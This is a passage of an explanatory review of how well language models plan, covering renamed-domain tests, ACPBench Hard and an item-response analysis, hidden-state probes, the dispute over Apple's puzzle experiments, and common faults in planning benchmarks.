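Both models are far smaller than DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and ten training domains may be too few to learn planning in general. Belcamino and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own setting. Much larger models do better on Rovers, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 tasks with names replaced by random strings and did not identify the domain. But its training data probably included material about Rovers, so this result does not prove that it could handle a domain nobody has written about.

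### Planning or reading

A model may score lower on renamed tasks because the new names are harder to read, not because it plans from memory. People who had to solve Blocksworld with 16-character strings as names would also confuse some of the strings and make more mistakes, but nobody would conclude that they couldn't plan. Still, the rules in the prompt fully define every name, so an agent that loses track of unfamiliar terms has a real weakness, whether or not we call it a failure to plan.

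Difficulty reading the disguised names was probably not GPT-4's whole problem. Valmeekam and colleagues put a dictionary in the prompt that translated Mystery Blocksworld back into ordinary Blocksworld, but GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the tasks, compared with about 35% with ordinary names. The later result with DeepSeek R1 suggests the opposite, since it planned well once the tasks had familiar names again. The tests differed, however, because GPT-4 had to apply the dictionary while it planned, whereas DeepSeek R1 received tasks that were already rewritten.

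Another approach is to have the model translate the task into a formal language and leave the planning to a program. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) compared models that wrote plans with models that only translated the task. Nonsense names made the plan writers do far worse but barely affected the translators, which suggests that reading the task was not the main difficulty. But a translator can copy a strange name into the formal version without keeping track of what it stands for, while a model writing a plan has to do so at every step.

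Obadinma and Zhu found the opposite with their specially chosen names. In one test, DeepSeek R1 turned the task into an optimisation problem and wrote code for a solver. This method solved 98% of the Unlock tasks with ordinary names and 3% with the chosen names. Names don't affect a solver, so the errors must have come from how the model described the task to it.

The kind of disguise also matters. GPT-4 and o1-preview did worse with random strings than with misleading words, but *EvoPlan* (2026) reports that misleading words were hardest for Qwen3-32B and made its reasoning much longer. Formatting can also affect scores. When Belcamino and colleagues removed the brackets and time stamps from the plans in their training data, their model's average score fell to 72.2%, about as far as it fell with new names, and its Blocksworld score fell from 90% to 4%. That change removed no meaning, so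 a drop after renaming may partly reflect a general sensitivity to how the text looks.

An experiment to settle the dispute would first measure how well the model reads the problem, separately from how well it plans. For each kind of name, researchers could describe a state and ask the model whether a certain action is allowed and what it would change. These questions use the same names and rules as the planning task but don't require the model to choose actions. Researchers could then have the model practice with the new names until it answered as accurately as it does with ordinary ones. If it still planned worse with the new names, the ordinary names must have been helping it choose actions.

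The examiners would also need newly invented domains, each in a version with ordinary words and a version with disguised ones. If disguised names only make a problem harder to read, they should lower a model's performance about as much in a new domain as in a famous one. If the model relies on remembered methods, renaming should lower its performance more in the famous domain, because it has no remembered method for the new one. Ordinary words would still help somewhat in a new domain, since a reader who knows what a key is will expect it to open a door. The examiners would therefore have to choose words that describe the objects without hinting at the plan.

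## Tests of the separate skills that planning needs

A low score on whole plans doesn't show which part of planning went wrong. As Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out, a run may fail because of one violated precondition or because it never came near the goal. Success can be just as hard to interpret, because a model that follows the two-stage policy can solve a Blocksworld task without comparing different ways to do it. Some researchers therefore test the parts of planning one at a time.

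### Eight questions that a planner has to answer

Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench*, used yes/no and multiple-choice questions about seven planning skills. OpenAI's o1 models made large gains on the multiple-choice questions but no notable progress on the yes/no ones. A planner, however, has to come up with the answers itself. The follow-up, *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025), therefore offers no options to choose from and adds an eighth skill. It has 1,040 questions, ten of each type in each of 13 domains. The table shows the best score among the 15 models tested:

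| Question type | What the model must write | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Every action that is possible now | 44% | o1-preview |
| Progression | Every fact that a given action makes true or false | 89% | o1-preview |
| Reachability | A fact that can never become true, or "None" | 68% | GPT OSS 120B |
| Action reachability | An action that can never become possible, or "None" | 13% | GPT OSS 120B |
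| Validation | The position of the first forbidden action in a sequence | 78% | o1-mini |
| Justification | A given plan without one or two unnecessary actions | 65% | DeepSeek V3 |
| Landmarks | A landmark that is not already true or part of the goal | 56% | o1-preview |
| Next action | An action that brings the goal one step closer | 80% | o1-preview |

One domain has a ferry that carries one car at a time. In an applicability question, the ferry is at location l0 with car c2 on board, and seven other cars are waiting there. The ferry is full, so no other car can board, and the only possible actions are unloading c2 at l0 and sailing to l1. The model scores a point only if it lists exactly these two actions.

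In one landmark question, the ferry is at l1 carrying car c6, which has to go to l0. c4 also has to cross to l0, and c3 has to cross the other way. One correct answer is that c3 must be on board at some point. Another is that the ferry must be empty at some point, because c6 has to get off before any other car can get on. But "c1 is on board" is not a landmark, because c1 is already where it belongs and a plan can leave it there.

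Some of the low scores are partly due to strict scoring. On applicability questions, one missing action makes the whole answer wrong. o1-preview answered all of these questions correctly in Blocksworld but none in a household domain where an average of 66 actions are possible at once. With partial credit, its overall score would rise from 44% to 57%. On validation questions it scored only 26%, but 86% of its wrong answers were off by one position, which suggests it had more trouble counting than spotting the forbidden action.

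Kokel and colleagues also limited answers to 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for the GPT OSS models. The 1,000-token limit probably hurt DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that scored lower than the non-reasoning DeepSeek V3 on six of the eight types.

### Evidence for two abilities

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the 1,040 questions to open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The models answered directly, after written reasoning, or as agents that could keep notes in files, such as a list of dead ends.

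Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether the uneven scores reflect one planning ability or several. They used *item response theory*, a statistical method from educational testing. It treats each combination of a model and a way of answering as a test-taker with an ability θ, and gives each question a difficulty *b*. If there is only one ability, the probability of a correct answer is

*p* = σ(θ − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

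The function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. Huang and colleagues compared versions with one to four abilities and preferred one with two:

*p* = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂)

Because the formula multiplies the two parts, a correct answer requires both abilities. Suppose a model's first ability exceeds the difficulty of a question by 3, but its second falls short by 2. The two parts are then 0.95 and 0.12, and the model has an 11% chance of answering correctly. If its first ability improves to 6 above the difficulty, the chance rises only to 12%. In a version that adds the abilities, the same improvement would raise the chance from 73% to 98%.

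Huang and colleagues compared the versions by holding back some of the answers and predicting whether each was right or wrong. The version that multiplies two abilities predicted 86.1% of these correctly, compared with 84.7% for both the version with one ability and the version that adds two. Using four abilities raised this only to 86.3%. These differences are small, and the comparison relied on 27 test-takers, many of them the same model answering in a different way.

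Huang and colleagues named the two abilities after the kinds of questions that rely most on each, because the statistics don't show what the abilities are. *Operational reasoning* means following actions and their effects, and it matters most in applicability, progression, validation and next-action questions. *Structural enumeration* means working out what is reachable or unavoidable, and it matters most in landmark questions and the two kinds of reachability questions.

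Operational reasoning improved with model size and with written reasoning, but structural enumeration barely changed. With each one-unit increase in the logarithm of model size, estimated operational ability rose by 4.34 and structural ability by 0.07. Written reasoning raised operational ability by 1.81 and lowered structural ability by 0.39. Keeping notes in files raised operational ability by 1.97 and lowered structural ability by 1.19.

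A model with file notes made a typical structural mistake in a delivery domain. It was asked for an action that could never become possible, and it named a flight between two airports that was possible immediately. It had wrongly assumed that one of the two places had no airport, and it never finished checking. One correct answer would have been unloading a parcel from a plane at a place without an airport.

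Scores on structural questions can rise even when structural ability has plateaued. The largest Qwen3.5 model answered 57% of the reachability questions correctly after written reasoning, about twice the 29% average that Huang and colleagues report for such questions. Under the formula, every question requires both abilities, so better operational reasoning can account for a gain like this.

### What helped on the structural questions

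Huang and colleagues also tested what kind of help the models needed. In one test, the model wrote and ran a program to list everything reachable. In another, the researchers supplied a correct list, shortened if it was too long. In a third, the model analysed its failed attempts and tried again. The table shows the results for the Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters:

| Question type | Written reasoning | Own program | Supplied list | Learning from failed attempts |
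|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | 57% | 35% | 70% | 63% |
| Landmarks | 54% | 22% | 52% | 65% |
| Action reachability | 7% | 8% | 10% | 8% |
| Applicability | 39% | 28% | 44% | 47% |
| Progression | 76% | 13% | 75% | 82% |
| Validation | 93% | 55% | 95% | 96% |

The reachability scores support the idea that the model can use a list of reachable facts but has trouble producing one. Its programs failed mostly because they described the task incorrectly. They produced a correct list for 325 of the 1,040 questions, and all 325 final answers were right. When the researchers gave the model an incomplete list, its reachability score fell to 37%, presumably because it treated the missing facts as unreachable.

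The evidence from the other two structural types is weaker. The list didn't help with landmarks, but there was little reason to expect it to, since a fact can be reachable without being unavoidable. The model's score of just 10% on action reachability is more puzzling, because with a complete list of reachable actions, it only has to name an action that isn't on it.

The ferry domain suggests an explanation. In Kokel and colleagues' example, the stored answer is to sail from l0 to l0. The PDDL explicitly forbids this, but the English description only implies the rule by saying that the ferry connects each location with "each other location". Many of the correct answers in their tests were similarly odd, such as stacking a block on itself. A model may understand the domain well and still never think of such an action. However, DeepSeek V3's score rose only from 5% to 9% when the prompt also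 included the PDDL, so unclear wording can't be the whole explanation.

Nearly all models score close to zero on action reachability, which makes improvements in structural ability hard to measure. Learning from failed attempts raised the estimate of structural ability at least as clearly as the supplied list did. The plateau is therefore real for the methods Huang and colleagues compared first, but it isn't a fixed limit, even in these small models.

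### Frontier models and whole plans

The study's main limitation is that Huang and colleagues tested no models above 27 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that larger models may have different structural abilities. There appear to be no published ACPBench Hard scores for the frontier models of 2026.

The nearest evidence comes from *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026), which uses questions about Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. The questions cover whether a certain move can ever happen (the same problem as action reachability), whether the system can get stuck, how many states it can reach in a few moves, and how few moves it needs to collect enough tokens in one place.

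On the hardest questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 31% at medium reasoning effort, 60% at high and 78% at the highest setting. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 72%. Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters scored 26%, about the same as guessing. More reasoning helps a frontier model with questions of this general kind, so the plateau in small models probably doesn't extend to frontier models. The comparison is loose, though, because the scores are averages over several skills, and half the questions need only a yes or no.

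Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 47% on the same questions, although in tests by Corrêa and colleagues it solved more competition tasks than the best planner. These results are compatible because many planning tasks require little structural enumeration. For example, the two-stage policy for Blocksworld requires a model to follow many actions correctly, but not to work out whether a fact is reachable or which facts are landmarks. Competition tasks also normally have a solution, so a model rarely needs to recognise an impossible goal. When Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included tasks without a solution, the older models they tested recognised them in under 10% of attempts.

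A weakness in structural enumeration explains at most part of Gemini's failures. If it explained all of them, Gemini should do worst where a careless move can make the goal unreachable, as in Sokoban and Floortile. But Gemini solved 25 Floortile tasks while the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 21, and it fell further behind the planner in Rovers than in Sokoban.

### Planning knowledge inside the network

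A model may also contain information that its answers don't reflect. Huang and colleagues looked for such information in the *hidden states* of the Qwen3.5 models, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text. They gave the models candidate answers to the planning questions and trained a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts from the hidden states whether an answer is valid. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' own judgments. In 32% of cases, the probe was right and the model was wrong.

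The probe scored highest on progression, at 88%. It scored 71% on reachability and about 58% on landmarks and action reachability. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models partly lack structural ability and don't just fail to express it.

A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information related to the right answer, but not that the model uses it. Because the probe learns from labelled examples, it may pick up something that merely tends to accompany valid answers, such as their wording. To show that the model uses the information, researchers would have to change it inside the network and see whether the model's answer changes. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the network may store it in a form too complex for a simple formula to read.

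The 50% for the models' verdicts is also surprisingly low, since Huang and colleagues report averages between about 63% and 85% on yes/no versions of the questions, depending on the type. The gap between the information in the models and their answers may therefore depend heavily on how researchers pose the questions.

Training on plans can make such information much easier to find. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) examined language models trained further on sequences of valid actions. Probes of the models' hidden states could classify a given next action as allowed or not with almost perfect accuracy.

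Other studies look for signs that a model prepares what it will write later. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose possible rhyme words before it began the second line of a couplet. When they suppressed the chosen word inside the network, the model ended the line differently. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone provides, because it shows that the model used the word it had chosen.

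Choosing a rhyme is still very different from planning a sequence of actions. For a rhyme, the model needs one target word a few words ahead, and many different lines can lead to it. In the three-block task, it has to find six actions in the right order, and each action changes which ones are possible next.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that how far ahead a network looks also depends on the task, and that hidden states keep some information about correct continuations the model doesn't use. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers found signs of the best moves up to three turns ahead in a chess program, and of whole sequences of box pushes in a program trained to play Sokoban. Language models show much less sign of looking ahead in ordinary text. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes could predict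 a word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on how common each word is.

The closest evidence on sequences of actions comes from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which used probes on the hidden states of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to predict its upcoming moves. The best probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best result for predicting all of the next five moves was 7.3%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The hidden states therefore contain a rough plan, but the probes could rarely predict more than the first few moves correctly.

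## How flawed evaluations understate or overstate planning ability

Planning researchers found serious faults in their own tests long before anyone gave those tests to a language model. A very simple program once won a contest meant to reward a sophisticated ability, and the ranking of planners has often depended on which problems the organisers picked. Tests of language models have repeated some of these mistakes and added new ones, with some faults making models look worse at planning than they are and others making them look better.

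### Lessons from the planning competitions

In 2004 the International Planning Competition added a contest in *probabilistic planning*, where an action can have several outcomes, each with a known probability. Most entrants weighed these outcomes against each other, but the winner ignored the probabilities almost completely. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes how it worked. The program kept only the most likely outcome of each action, which turned the problem into a classical one, and passed this simpler problem to the planner FF. It followed FF's plan until it reached a state the plan hadn't predicted, then called FF again from that state.

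This works well when bad luck only causes delay. In the contest's version of Blocksworld, the arm sometimes dropped a block on the table, and the program could plan again from there. FF-Replan did much worse where bad luck could make the goal unreachable, as in a version with exploding blocks. But the other entrants all failed on the exploding blocks too, so this weakness did little to hurt its standing in the contest.

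FF-Replan did not enter the 2006 contest, but Yoon and colleagues later ran a newer version on the contest's 135 problems. In this version, FF could assume that each action would have whichever of its possible outcomes suited the plan. It had the highest success rate in five of the nine domains and came second in the rest, which was better overall than the official winner. It succeeded more than 80% of the time in a domain about driving with a risk of flat tyres, but Yoon and colleagues found that many of these problems needed no careful choice of route. They suggested that organisers use a replanner when designing problems, to make sure that a planner can't succeed by ignoring the probabilities.

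Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out which problems need reasoning about probability. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarises their conditions. There must be several ways to reach the goal, and the planner's choices must affect which one it takes. Some choices must also be more likely than others to end in a state from which the goal can't be reached, while still having a chance of success.

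In one example, a person is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the person calls for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back. Climbing down without it ends in a fatal fall 40% of the time. A program that keeps only the most likely outcome treats the climb as safe and chooses it because the plan is shorter. It therefore succeeds 60% of the time, although calling for help would always work. One remedy is to give each outcome a cost of −ln *p*, where *p* is its probability. Climbing down safely has a cost of −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, and calling for help has a cost of 0, so the program calls for help. But in many other problems this method still misses the best plan.

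Each classical planning competition compared planners on that year's problems, so it was hard to tell whether the field was improving. Lequen and colleagues ran 29 planners from 1998 to 2023 on the same modern computers, using 42 domains from past competitions. They used larger tasks because the original ones are often too easy for modern planners. The best planner from 1998 solved 42 tasks, FF from 2000 solved 537, and the best from 2023 solved 953.

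Planners improved less steadily than the contest results suggest. No planner released between FF and LAMA (2008) solved as many of these tasks as FF. Neither 2004 version of Fast Downward did, although Fast Downward won the contest that year. Some old planners are still the best in particular domains. System R, from 2000, solves all 30 tasks in a domain called Scanalyzer, where almost no other planner solves more than 20. In Satellite, a planner from 2002 solves about twice as many tasks as recent ones. The choice of domains therefore affects how planners rank, as it affected the near-tie between GPT-5 and LAMA.

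Lequen and colleagues left out the SGPlan family of planners after reading the source code of its 2008 entry and confirming that it relied on knowledge about particular domains. This knowledge gave it an unfair advantage in a contest on unseen problems. A language model that recognises Blocksworld and applies a method it has read about has a similar advantage, although it breaks no rule and nobody can find the method by reading the model's code.

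### Apple's puzzle experiments

The best-known dispute over a planning evaluation for language models began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple. It tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules: the Towers of Hanoi, a river-crossing puzzle, Blocksworld, and a game of swapping red and blue checkers. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

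On every puzzle, success fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, although they had plenty left. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) blamed the design of the tests, arguing that some answers were too long for the models to write and that some puzzles had no solution. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, wrote most of this reply.

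### The Towers of Hanoi and the token limit

In the Towers of Hanoi, a stack of disks has to move from one peg to another, with a third peg to spare. Only one disk can move at a time, and a disk can never go on top of a smaller one. To move *n* disks, a player first moves the upper *n* − 1 disks to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk, and finally moves the others back on top of it. If *M*(*n*) is the number of moves, then

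*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1, with *M*(1) = 1, which gives *M*(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1.

Lawsen estimated that writing one move takes about ten tokens. The final list of moves then takes up the following share of 64,000 tokens, without counting any reasoning:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
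| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

No model could write out the moves for 13 disks within this limit, however well it planned. Shojaee and colleagues removed the tasks with more than 12 disks from a revised version of their study. But success rates had already begun to collapse at seven or eight disks, where the answer takes up only a few per cent of the limit.

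Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models made mistakes long before the end. With eight disks, the first wrong move came around move 40 of 255. With about ten disks, it usually came within the first 100 of roughly 1,000 moves. A model that stops to save space should leave a correct but unfinished list, so stopping early can't explain these errors. A model that expects a very long answer might still reason less carefully from the start, and the falling amount of reasoning fits that explanation.

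Having more moves to get wrong doesn't fully explain the collapse either. If every move had the same chance of error, and the first error came at move 40 on average, the error rate would be 2.5% per move. The model would then complete the 31 moves for five disks only about 46% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, so its error rate must have risen as the puzzle grew.

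Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether randomness caused the collapse, since models normally choose each token partly at random. When DeepSeek R1 always chose the most likely token, it still collapsed at eight disks. With the usual randomness, it succeeded in 18.2% of eight-disk attempts and collapsed at nine disks.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tried to remove the length problem. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position and asked for only the next few moves, then repeated this from the new position. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns struggled with as few as four. The copies rarely broke the rules but often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

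This is good evidence that long answers weren't the only difficulty, but splitting up the task may have made each part harder to understand. The standard method starts with all the disks on one peg, so a model that starts in the middle first has to work out how far the solution has progressed.

### Writing a program for the puzzle

Lawsen gave several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, a 15-disk puzzle and asked them to write a short program that prints the moves instead of listing every move. The models were highly accurate, though Lawsen could afford only a few trials. They needed fewer than 5,000 tokens, while the full list would have taken more than 300,000.

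Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. They had also put the solution method in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size, both in the Towers of Hanoi and in the less familiar checkers game. Since the models no longer had to discover a method, this suggests that their main difficulty was following a long procedure correctly.

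For an agent that can run code, a correct program is a complete solution, so Lawsen's version of the test better estimates what such an agent can do. Apple's version is more informative about work the model must do without tools. Neither version tests whether a model can find a method for an unfamiliar puzzle, because many textbooks explain how to solve the Towers of Hanoi.

### River crossings with no solution

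In the river-crossing puzzle, *n* actors and their *n* agents must cross a river in a boat that holds *k* people. An actor may never be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. According to Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, any number of pairs can cross if *k* ≥ 4, but at most 2*k* − 1 pairs can cross in a smaller boat.

Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs. With that boat, the puzzle can be solved for at most five pairs, so every task with six or more was impossible. Their program marked every answer to these tasks wrong, and would have done so even if a model had correctly replied that there was no solution. They could have caught this by running a complete planner. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either bank, which gives 2¹³ or 8,192 combinations, and the planner can search them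 all in moments.

In the revised version, Shojaee and colleagues kept only tasks with fewer than six pairs. They point out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, although the three-pair task can be solved in 11 crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually broke a rule after about four crossings.

When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable tasks, it reliably took 100 actor-agent pairs across with a boat for four. A very simple solution works for this task. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Every actor is always with the right agent, so no move breaks the rule about agents. The result shows that Gemini can accurately repeat a simple pattern for the 197 crossings that 100 pairs need, though the researchers present it as strong reasoning on a large problem.

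The results for smaller boats are more informative. Gemini had the most trouble with five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of crossings work, but little difficulty with a two-person boat, which can get at most three pairs across. The early failures in Apple's tests were therefore a weakness of particular models, not of reasoning models in general.

### What remains of Apple's findings

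Apple's results still show that several leading models of early 2025 could not reliably follow a long procedure, even when the prompt explained it and they had enough tokens. The results for river-crossing puzzles with no solution and for Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks don't measure planning ability.

The evidence for a fundamental barrier has not held up well. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5-mini, a small model, Hanoi tasks of increasing size, and it solved 73% without help. The longest valid plan in tests by Corrêa and colleagues was also well over the 1,023 moves that ten disks need. The decline in reasoning near the point of collapse remains unexplained. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also observed it, and think models reason less when they assess a task as too hard for them.

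Lawsen also found a flaw in the Blocksworld tests. The prompt instructed models to use the fewest moves possible, but the checker accepted any valid plan. A model that followed the instructions may therefore have searched for a shortest plan, which is an NP-hard problem, even though finding one earned no extra credit.

### Formats and answer keys

A model can also lose points for a correct plan in an unexpected format. In Logistics, a model may write "truck0" where the official name is "t0". Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal wrote a program that accepts both (*How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, 2025). It follows fixed rules, so it can't accidentally repair a bad plan, as a language model used for the same job might.

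Even with this leniency, 58.3% of the invalid plans broke a rule in the first action. On average, a model's plan had 3.55 actions before the first forbidden one, while the shortest solutions averaged 9.47. In one task with three blocks, Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters first tried to pick up a block that wasn't on the table, although two actions would have solved it. Format problems therefore can't account for most of the failures in these tests.

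Armony and colleagues also object to scoring plans only as right or wrong, because a plan with one small slip then scores the same as nonsense. The position of the first forbidden action distinguishes the two, but it is a poor measure of progress towards the goal. Armony and colleagues found that invalid plans with no forbidden actions rarely got much closer to the goal.

A more basic problem with tests in everyday language is that the official answers may be wrong. Google's Natural Plan tests models on scheduling meetings, planning visits to friends and arranging trips between cities. La Malfa and colleagues checked its answer key after noticing very uneven results. Some of the scheduling questions had several correct answers, but the key listed only one.

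The trip questions depend on an unstated convention. Suppose someone wants to spend three days in Rome and four in Paris. The answer key counts the day of the flight as a day in both cities, so the trip takes six days. A model that counts it only as a day in Rome needs seven, and gets no credit if the question allows six. According to La Malfa and colleagues, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted the flight day in only one city.

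| Natural Plan task | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling meetings | 82.9% | 93.0% |
| Visiting friends | 85.3% | 84.4% |
| Planning trips | 5.3% | 98.4% |

The two models are fairly close on the first two tasks, so a gap of 93 percentage points on the third is very unlikely to reflect planning ability. GPT-5.4 probably counts travel days the way its predecessors did. Gemini may interpret the question as the question's writers intended, or it may have been trained on the benchmark.

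These tasks may not be the right kind of test for planning. La Malfa and colleagues describe them as constraint satisfaction, in which a solver looks for values that meet a set of conditions, such as a meeting time when everyone is free. Katz and colleagues recommend asking whether the order of the decisions matters. If it doesn't, as in Sudoku, a planner is the wrong program to compare a model with.

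Errors can also arise when a program translates formal domains into English. Katz and colleagues found one in an early version of AutoPlanBench, a set of planning tests in English. In a domain about preparing to watch a film, the action "get-pop" means fetching a soda, but the program translated it as "get population of an object".

### Tasks that a model has seen before

Many planning tasks and their solutions are on the internet, so a model may have seen the answers in training. One popular test uses the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Katz and colleagues point out that the test's creators copied the puzzles from a website, and that the small crosswords in another popular test also came from a website. They also cite a study that found that leading models have memorised PDDL descriptions.

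The obvious remedy is to generate new tasks, which free programs can do for dozens of PDDL domains. Renaming the actions and objects also makes recall harder, but it may make the task harder to understand. According to Katz and colleagues, a follow-up study with newly generated tasks showed that overlap with training data can substantially inflate planning scores. That study used Countdown, which generalizes the Game of 24 to more numbers and different targets.

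However, part of any fall in scores on Countdown may occur because its puzzles are harder. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) counts 30,965,760 ways to order six numbers, place the brackets and choose the operations. The same formula gives only 7,680 for four numbers. A better test for memorization would use new four-number puzzles with a target of 24 that are about as hard as the old ones.

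The closest thing to such a comparison comes from mathematics. Shojaee and colleagues compared models on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. People did better on the 2025 exam, which suggests it was no harder, but the models did worse. The 2024 questions may well have been in the models' training data.

Testing a model on new instances of a puzzle doesn't remove what it already knows about the puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Towers of Hanoi but only about four in the river crossing, even though an 11-move crossing takes much less search. Shojaee and colleagues think larger river-crossing puzzles are probably rarer on the web.

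Copies can also appear by accident when researchers train and test a model on tasks from the same generator. Katz and colleagues warn that two tasks may look different but have the same structure. For example, three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, which gives 13 × 12 = 156 tasks with different starting and final arrangements. Only 26 of these tasks are distinct if we ignore the names of the blocks, because each appears six times with the names swapped. A random split of the 156 tasks would put a renamed copy of almost every test task in the training set.

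Some researchers try to avoid this by testing on larger tasks, but a larger task doesn't always need a longer plan. Katz and colleagues describe a test with up to 20 blocks in which no plan was longer than ten actions. Moving a block takes two actions, so at most five blocks could move and the rest stayed in place. A model could do well on these tasks without learning to plan further ahead than in training.

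### Unreliable judges and checkers

Researchers sometimes use another language model to judge plans written in ordinary English. To test how stable these judgments are, La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade the same GPT-5.4 answers three times. The success rate on the visiting-friends task varied by 12 percentage points between gradings. The average variation over seven tasks was 6.8 points, which is larger than many published differences between planning methods.

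Four of the seven tasks came from PlanBench, where a validator can check plans exactly. The judge's results varied by 6 to 10 points on these tasks, so using a validator would have removed a large source of error. Repeating the grading shows how much the judge's verdicts vary, but not whether they are consistently too strict or too generous. A judge that can't solve the task itself may make the same mistake every time.

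Ordinary code can also misjudge plans. Katz and colleagues found that some researchers write their own checking code for a particular puzzle, and that this code may not test whether every action is allowed. In the three-block task, suppose a model stacks A on B while C is still on A. A checker that only records where the model says it puts each block would accept this move, while VAL would reject it. This kind of fault can only raise the model's score, because the checker never rejects a plan that works.

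### Whether classical standards suit real tasks

Exact rules and independent validators suit puzzles better than much of the work people give agents, where a plan may be useful without being formally valid. A strict test might therefore give low scores to the systems people find most helpful. Katz and colleagues still want researchers to define a version of the task with a clear test of success before making claims about planning.

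A related argument is that models have read so much of the internet that tests can no longer be free of material they have already seen, so researchers should use harder and more realistic tests instead. Katz and colleagues support new and harder tasks but warn that the answers may become impossible to check reliably, and that a single score may mix planning with reading, searching for information and using tools.

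The trip questions in Natural Plan had both problems. They resemble real requests, which are often unclear, but a travel agent would ask whether the day of the flight counts. Models taking the test couldn't ask, and were penalised for giving one of two reasonable answers. Katz and colleagues suggest reporting results for each stage of a task separately. Examiners could first test whether a model notices what is unclear, then tell it whether the flight day counts and test whether it can plan the trip. This would keep the realistic wording while making the planning score meaningful.

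The table lists the faults, the direction in which each one usually pushes a model's score, and a way to remove it:

| Fault | Effect on the score | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The answer exceeds the token limit | Too low | Calculate its length beforehand, or accept a program |
| The task has no solution | Too low | Run a complete planner first |
| The checker accepts only one format | Too low | Accept equivalent names and layouts |
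| The answer key is wrong or incomplete | Usually too low | State the conventions and accept every valid answer |
| A simple method solves the task | Too high | Test a very simple program first |
| The model has seen the task | Too high | Generate new tasks of the same difficulty |
| Test tasks match training tasks | Too high | Remove tasks that differ only in their names |
| Large tasks need only short plans | Too high | Set the difficulty by plan length |
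| A language model judges the plans | Either | Use a plan validator |
| The checker allows forbidden actions | Too high | Use an independent validator, such as VAL |

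## Systems that combine a language model with a planner

A classical planner doesn't lose track of facts, but it only accepts problems written in PDDL, which somebody has to write. A language model can take a request in ordinary language but makes mistakes in long plans. Researchers have therefore combined the two. The model can translate the request into PDDL for a planner to solve, propose plans for a validator to check, or write a program that generates plans for a whole domain.

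### Translating a request into PDDL

LLM+P, which Liu and colleagues published in 2023, is an early system that uses the language model as a translator. *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025), a survey of about 80 papers, describes how it works. A person supplies the PDDL domain and a sample request from that domain with its translation. The model translates a new English request into a task file, which lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. A classical planner then solves the task.

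The planner guarantees that its plan is valid for the file it received. If the planner is complete, it will also find a plan whenever the file allows one, given enough time and memory. But nothing guarantees that the file matches the request.

When the domain is fixed and the request states every fact, models now translate it almost perfectly. According to the survey, a later system, TIC, reached nearly 100% accuracy on the LLM+P domains with GPT-3.5. In TIC, the model writes a simpler intermediate description and a logic program completes it.

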